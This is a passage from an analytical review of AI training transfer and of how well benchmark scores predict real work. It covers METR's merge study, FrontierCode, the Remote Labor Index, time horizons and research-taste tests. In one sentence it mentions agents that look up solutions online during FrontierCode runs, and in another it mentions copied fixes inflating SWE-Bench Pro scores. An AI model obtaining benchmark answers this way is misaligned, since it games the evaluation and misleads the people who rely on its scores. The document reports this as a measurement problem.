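**Training method** explains some of the disagreement. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of solutions often damages other skills. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their 4B model on 5,000 written mathematics solutions, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. In the Django study, DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers used reinforcement learning, was the only model with more gains than losses. But it was also the only one to start from Qwen3-32B, so the training method may not be the reason. *Terminal-Universe* shows that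 fine-tuning need not be harmful for two closely related kinds of agent work.

The starting model probably matters more than the disagreement over reinforcement learning suggests. The large gains outside mathematics come from base models, which still had to learn how to answer questions. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, and found much smaller changes. However, scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose both in the 14B experiment by Huan and colleagues, by 10.9 points, and in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, by 2.8 points after mathematics training.

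**Distance between tasks** is hard to judge from their subjects. Hu and colleagues tried to measure it by having a model label each step of a solution as planning, calculation, checking and so on, then comparing how often each kind of step occurred. On their scale, where 0 means identical proportions, mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, about the same as the average distance between two knowledge benchmarks (0.19). Code and knowledge were 0.69 apart. The short distance between mathematics and code fits the finding that mathematics training helped with code, but not the finding that code training failed to help with mathematics, because the distance is the same in both directions. The agent studies suggest that the form of the work may matter more than its subject. Office work and software repairs both require many steps with tools, whereas repairing a Django function in one reply does not,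 even though its code comes from the same project as many SWE-bench tasks.

**The outcome measure** can reverse the conclusion. Across the 18 open models that Hu and colleagues compared, scores outside the training domain fell by an average of 3.2 points but rose by an average of 91% in relative terms. A rise from 3% to 56% on AIME is a relative gain of well over 1,000%, and a few changes like that outweigh many ordinary losses. The transferability index also uses relative gains, so it will tend to look better when a model starts with a few very low scores.

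There is fairly good evidence that training on mathematics improves coding, at least when small models are trained with reinforcement learning. The evidence for transfer to factual subjects is weak and mixed. Training a base model on checkable tasks improves its conversational ability, but rewarding good conversation directly improves it much more.

### What small models leave open about frontier training

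Leading developers combine many kinds of data and reward rather than training a model on 5,000 mathematics problems alone. Each kind may protect the model from the side effects of the others. Even fairly small open models are now trained on broad mixtures. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers assembled about 490,000 training examples for command-line work alone, including 162,000 adapted mathematics problems and 64,000 examples from coding and software engineering collections.

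We can't predict the effect of training on a mixture of domains from the single-domain experiments. When Hu and colleagues trained their 1.5B model on equal parts mathematics, code and knowledge, its coding score rose by 1.9 points, but its mathematics score fell by 3.6 and its knowledge score by 2.2. They didn't try to find a good balance, and a model this small may have less room for several skills than a much larger one. They found no sign that larger models transfer better, but the largest they compared had 32 billion parameters, and some of the size comparisons also involved different starting models.

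Frontier models improve in many subjects at once, but separate training in each subject could produce the same pattern without any transfer. Training on a broad mixture of subjects makes the two explanations harder to tell apart because it leaves few subjects untrained. Researchers who study agents have a related difficulty because few public environments exist. Partly for this reason, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one environment at a time and tests them in the rest.

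A developer could get a clearer answer by training two copies of a large model, one on a broad mixture of tasks and the other on the same mixture with one subject, such as law, replaced by more of everything else. If the second copy improved at law almost as much as the first, most of the first copy's gain must have come from other subjects. If it hardly improved, the developer would know that the model needs training in law itself. The test would require a second training run, and the developer would have to make sure that no legal tasks remained in the second mixture.

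## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real work?

Training experiments can show whether learning one subject helps a model with another, but not whether the model produces usable work. To test that, researchers have asked programmers to review AI-written code that had already passed a benchmark's tests, and have given agents complete jobs taken from the work of freelancers and other professionals. Agents do much worse by these standards than you would expect from their benchmark scores, though they are improving quickly at some of this work.

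### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

In a real project, a maintainer would still need to approve a patch that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

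Maintainers don't always agree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged. They accepted 68%, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge its patches for 24%, its adjusted merge rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below its test score.

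The actual gap averaged 24 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, so it could be off by about 13 points either way. In the example, the adjusted merge rate could be from 30% to 44%, so a gap would remain, though its size could change.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. A model could therefore pass more tests without writing many more patches that maintainers would merge. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 patches, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed with only three more patches than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality.

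The study gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

METR does not interpret the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the models' patches more likely to be accepted. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to current models or to larger changes.

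### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a mark

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainer's standard into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

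One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. A user would see the same text, and a test that compared the output would pass. But if the developers later sent warnings to a different place, the first line would be separated from the rest. The patch therefore fails the maintainer's criteria.

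Some of FrontierCode's other checks are mechanical. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code and checks that they fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. Another check limits which files the agent may change. A language model can also adapt the hidden tests to the function names the agent chose. This prevents a good patch from failing because of a name, which could happen in SWE-bench Verified, but it makes the mark depend partly on the model that adapts the tests.

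Opus 4.8 had the highest scores in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The same model scored 73.0% in Cursor's restricted test of SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the gap must come from the choice of tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how often Opus writes working code of poor quality. METR's comparison is a better measure of that because both marks apply to the same patches.

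Lu and colleagues also report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer marking errors than rival benchmarks, but they apply the figure to false passes in one place and to all errors in another. They don't report whether maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria would make the same decisions. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of fixes that their own projects had accepted, so one maintainer's criteria are unlikely to represent every reviewer. The next version addressed a different weakness by giving zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

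### Did AI make developers faster?

AI-written code may not save time if someone has to check and correct it before a maintainer would accept it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI slowed them down. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* gives the slowdown as 19%. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues without help. METR now considers the slowdown slightly less surprising because maintainers would reject many patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

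The 19% figure from that trial is no guide to the effect of current agents, because the models have changed so much. METR's second study did not provide a reliable replacement. METR announced in February 2026 that it would redesign the study because wider use of AI had led to selection effects, according to a METR notice on Longterm Wiki. Selection effects arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. For instance, if the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to take part in an experiment that sometimes forbids it, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

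### Complete jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

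This rise is easier to compare with progress on other benchmarks if the percentages are converted into odds, or successes per failure. Doubling the odds turns a score of 2% into about 4%, and a score of 50% into about 67%. The table compares the Remote Labor Index with two automatically scored benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Marked by | Earlier score | Later score | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
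| Remote Labor Index | people | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 27-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro | tests | 43.6%, September 2025 | 80.3%, July 2026 | 5-fold |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | exact final answer | 19%, late 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | about 170-fold |

The comparison is rough because corrections to the answer key account for part of the rise on FrontierMath, faulty tests and copied fixes affect SWE-Bench Pro scores, and the periods differ in length. Still, agents' performance on freelance work did not clearly improve more slowly than their performance on work that a program can grade. They perform much worse on freelance work, where even the best agent falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

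The Remote Labor Index also separates models that score similarly elsewhere. Fable 5.2 is only five points ahead of Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index but completes about twice as many freelance projects. Astra has the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, so someone who chose an agent for freelance work by its mathematics score could choose the wrong one.

GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional occupations, also relies on human judgement. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) instead try to grade professional work automatically. With help from more than 250 experts, they collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to video editing. Many are projects that took the experts days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the usual professional software, and a program compares the agent's files with a hidden reference or checks them against a list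 of measurable criteria.

This method restricts which jobs the exam can include. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters", because a program can't check whether the design is good. They would accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare its maps and characters with those of the original. Both tasks require skill with the software, but only the first requires the agent to decide what makes a game good.

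Agents did poorly even on these checkable jobs. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, but less than 50% on the exam's easiest tier and less than 10% on its hardest. The average score of all the agents tested was below 1% on the hardest tier. Work can thus be hard for an agent even when a program can mark the result. These jobs are long, and many require the agent to switch between graphical software and code.

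Benchmark grading is also unreliable. *Veritas* (2026) audited the grading programs of 82 public tasks and found that 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. Since the 27 include errors in both directions, the audit doesn't show whether the published scores are too high or too low. It also found that 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE gave full marks even when one piece of the correct fix was missing.

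### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR's time horizons express a model's ability in human working time. The 50% horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

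success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks. A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably replace four hours of somebody's work.

In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

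The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, the true horizon behind an estimate of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. METR had also left failed human attempts out of its average times, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

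The difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common suggestion that METR's graph shows models will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's original tasks involved software, and Understanding AI points out that they were well defined, self-contained and easy to check, like the tasks in most benchmarks. Strong models had also begun to solve some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the models' time horizons. METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended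 ones.

### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies can compare these estimates with the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI did this for its researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, which was easier and more verifiable.

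Results depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Coding answers are supposed to be easy to check, so a lack of checkable answers is unlikely to fully explain these failures. Long tasks and large existing systems may be at least as big an obstacle.

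Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimates each model's 80% time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compares it with the 80% horizon on the companies' internal work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

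The ratio of 33 is the better measure of the gap, because 133 also includes the difference between OpenAI's models and the best ones available. Even 33 depends on converting an index score into a time horizon, which can introduce a large error. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam acknowledges critics have raised. If 15% of the employees' requests were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's tasks have been prepared for testing, so fewer of them should be impossible.

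An agent's time horizon is much shorter if it must succeed on 80% of tasks rather than 50%. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably around two hours. Such agents would be valuable to a researcher who can recognise and discard failed attempts, but much less valuable to one who has to check every result in detail.

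### Choosing what to work on

Deciding which experiment to run is some of the most valuable work in research, and evidence on how well models do it is mixed. Models do well when a measurement soon shows whether the choice was good.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' research judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A task might be to find the best way to fine-tune another model for a particular purpose. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model uses the same coding agent. A model with better judgement needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

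TasteVal shows that a skill that sounds subjective can be measured by its results. But its tasks have a goal set in advance, and the model can see from each experiment how close it is to that goal. Choosing a question that will prove important in three years comes with no such goal or feedback.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests something closer to that kind of decision. Models see two proposals for AI safety research and try to pick the one that experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

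With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. So even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the newer models' scores don't show that they have become worse. The gap between 60% and 77% is too large to be mainly due to chance, so TASTE is reasonable evidence that models are below the human level at this task. It gives no sign that they are improving.

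METR's November update included two similar tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. However, METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can meet that bar without being useful to METR. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

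### Is progress concentrated where answers can be checked?

These results have led to a dispute about how far AI progress will extend beyond mathematics and code. The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress, especially in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.
2. The method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.
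3. Skills learned on checkable tasks do not carry over well enough to make up for this.
4. Real jobs include enough of the other kind of work to limit what an agent can do alone.

If all four are true, benchmark scores will continue to rise much faster than the usefulness of AI in most jobs.

Good evidence supports the first two steps, at least with current methods. The third is partly wrong, since training small models on mathematics with a verifier also improves their conversation, though less than training them on conversation directly. The fourth is consistent with METR's merge study and Naam's comparison, but neither shows that a lack of checkable answers caused the failures. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug, which a better test could have caught.

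Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that the sceptics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd argues that models are already improving quickly at work that is hard to check, and that they carry over some of what they learn from more checkable tasks. Todd also argues that tasks differ only in how easily their results can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones, only more slowly. Todd therefore expects skills at hard-to-check work to lag by about two years, and thinks four more years on existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many of them. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

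Todd's evidence for fast improvement varies in quality:

- In a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and evaluators compare their scores with those of experts. Models are still below the experts, but would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. This is direct evidence about a skill that is hard to check, although the date depends on extrapolation.
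- On legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The level is low and the rise is fast.
- In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to the work of well-known authors more than half the time. This says something about short passages, but not about whether a model can write a good novel.
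- Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated now earn about 10% of book revenue. These figures show that people are buying the products. They don't show how good the work is, because low prices and large quantities could also raise sales.

The development of benchmarks also gives some support to the idea that checkability is a matter of degree. FrontierCode converts part of a maintainer's judgement into tests and criteria, and TasteVal measures the choice of experiments in terms of computing power. Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used, verifiable benchmark. But these conversions change the task. For example, the exam has agents reproduce a game instead of designing one. An agent may therefore improve only at the part of the task that the benchmark kept.

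Both sides could be right about the present, because a very large gap in time horizon can amount to a fairly short delay. In Naam's comparison for OpenAI, the time horizon in real work is 33 times shorter than the one that benchmarks suggest, a gap of about five doublings. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half, which is close to the delay that Todd expects.

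This only works if performance on real work improves at the same rate, and the evidence on that conflicts. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If it doubled only once a year, the same gap would take five years to close. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate, particularly if employees gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for rapid improvement because it applies the same standard to work that clients had bought, but it covers freelance projects, not running a research programme.

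To settle the question, researchers would need to give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks and judge the results by a fixed standard. METR's evaluation-design task is a start, but a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar does not give a growth rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Todd also argues that AI could improve much sooner by discovering more efficient learning algorithms, and that this search is probably a checkable task. TasteVal supports part of this argument, since models already choose experiments well when the goal is a measurable improvement. But if the search depends on recognising a promising idea before there are results to measure, TASTE and METR's test of evaluation design are more relevant.
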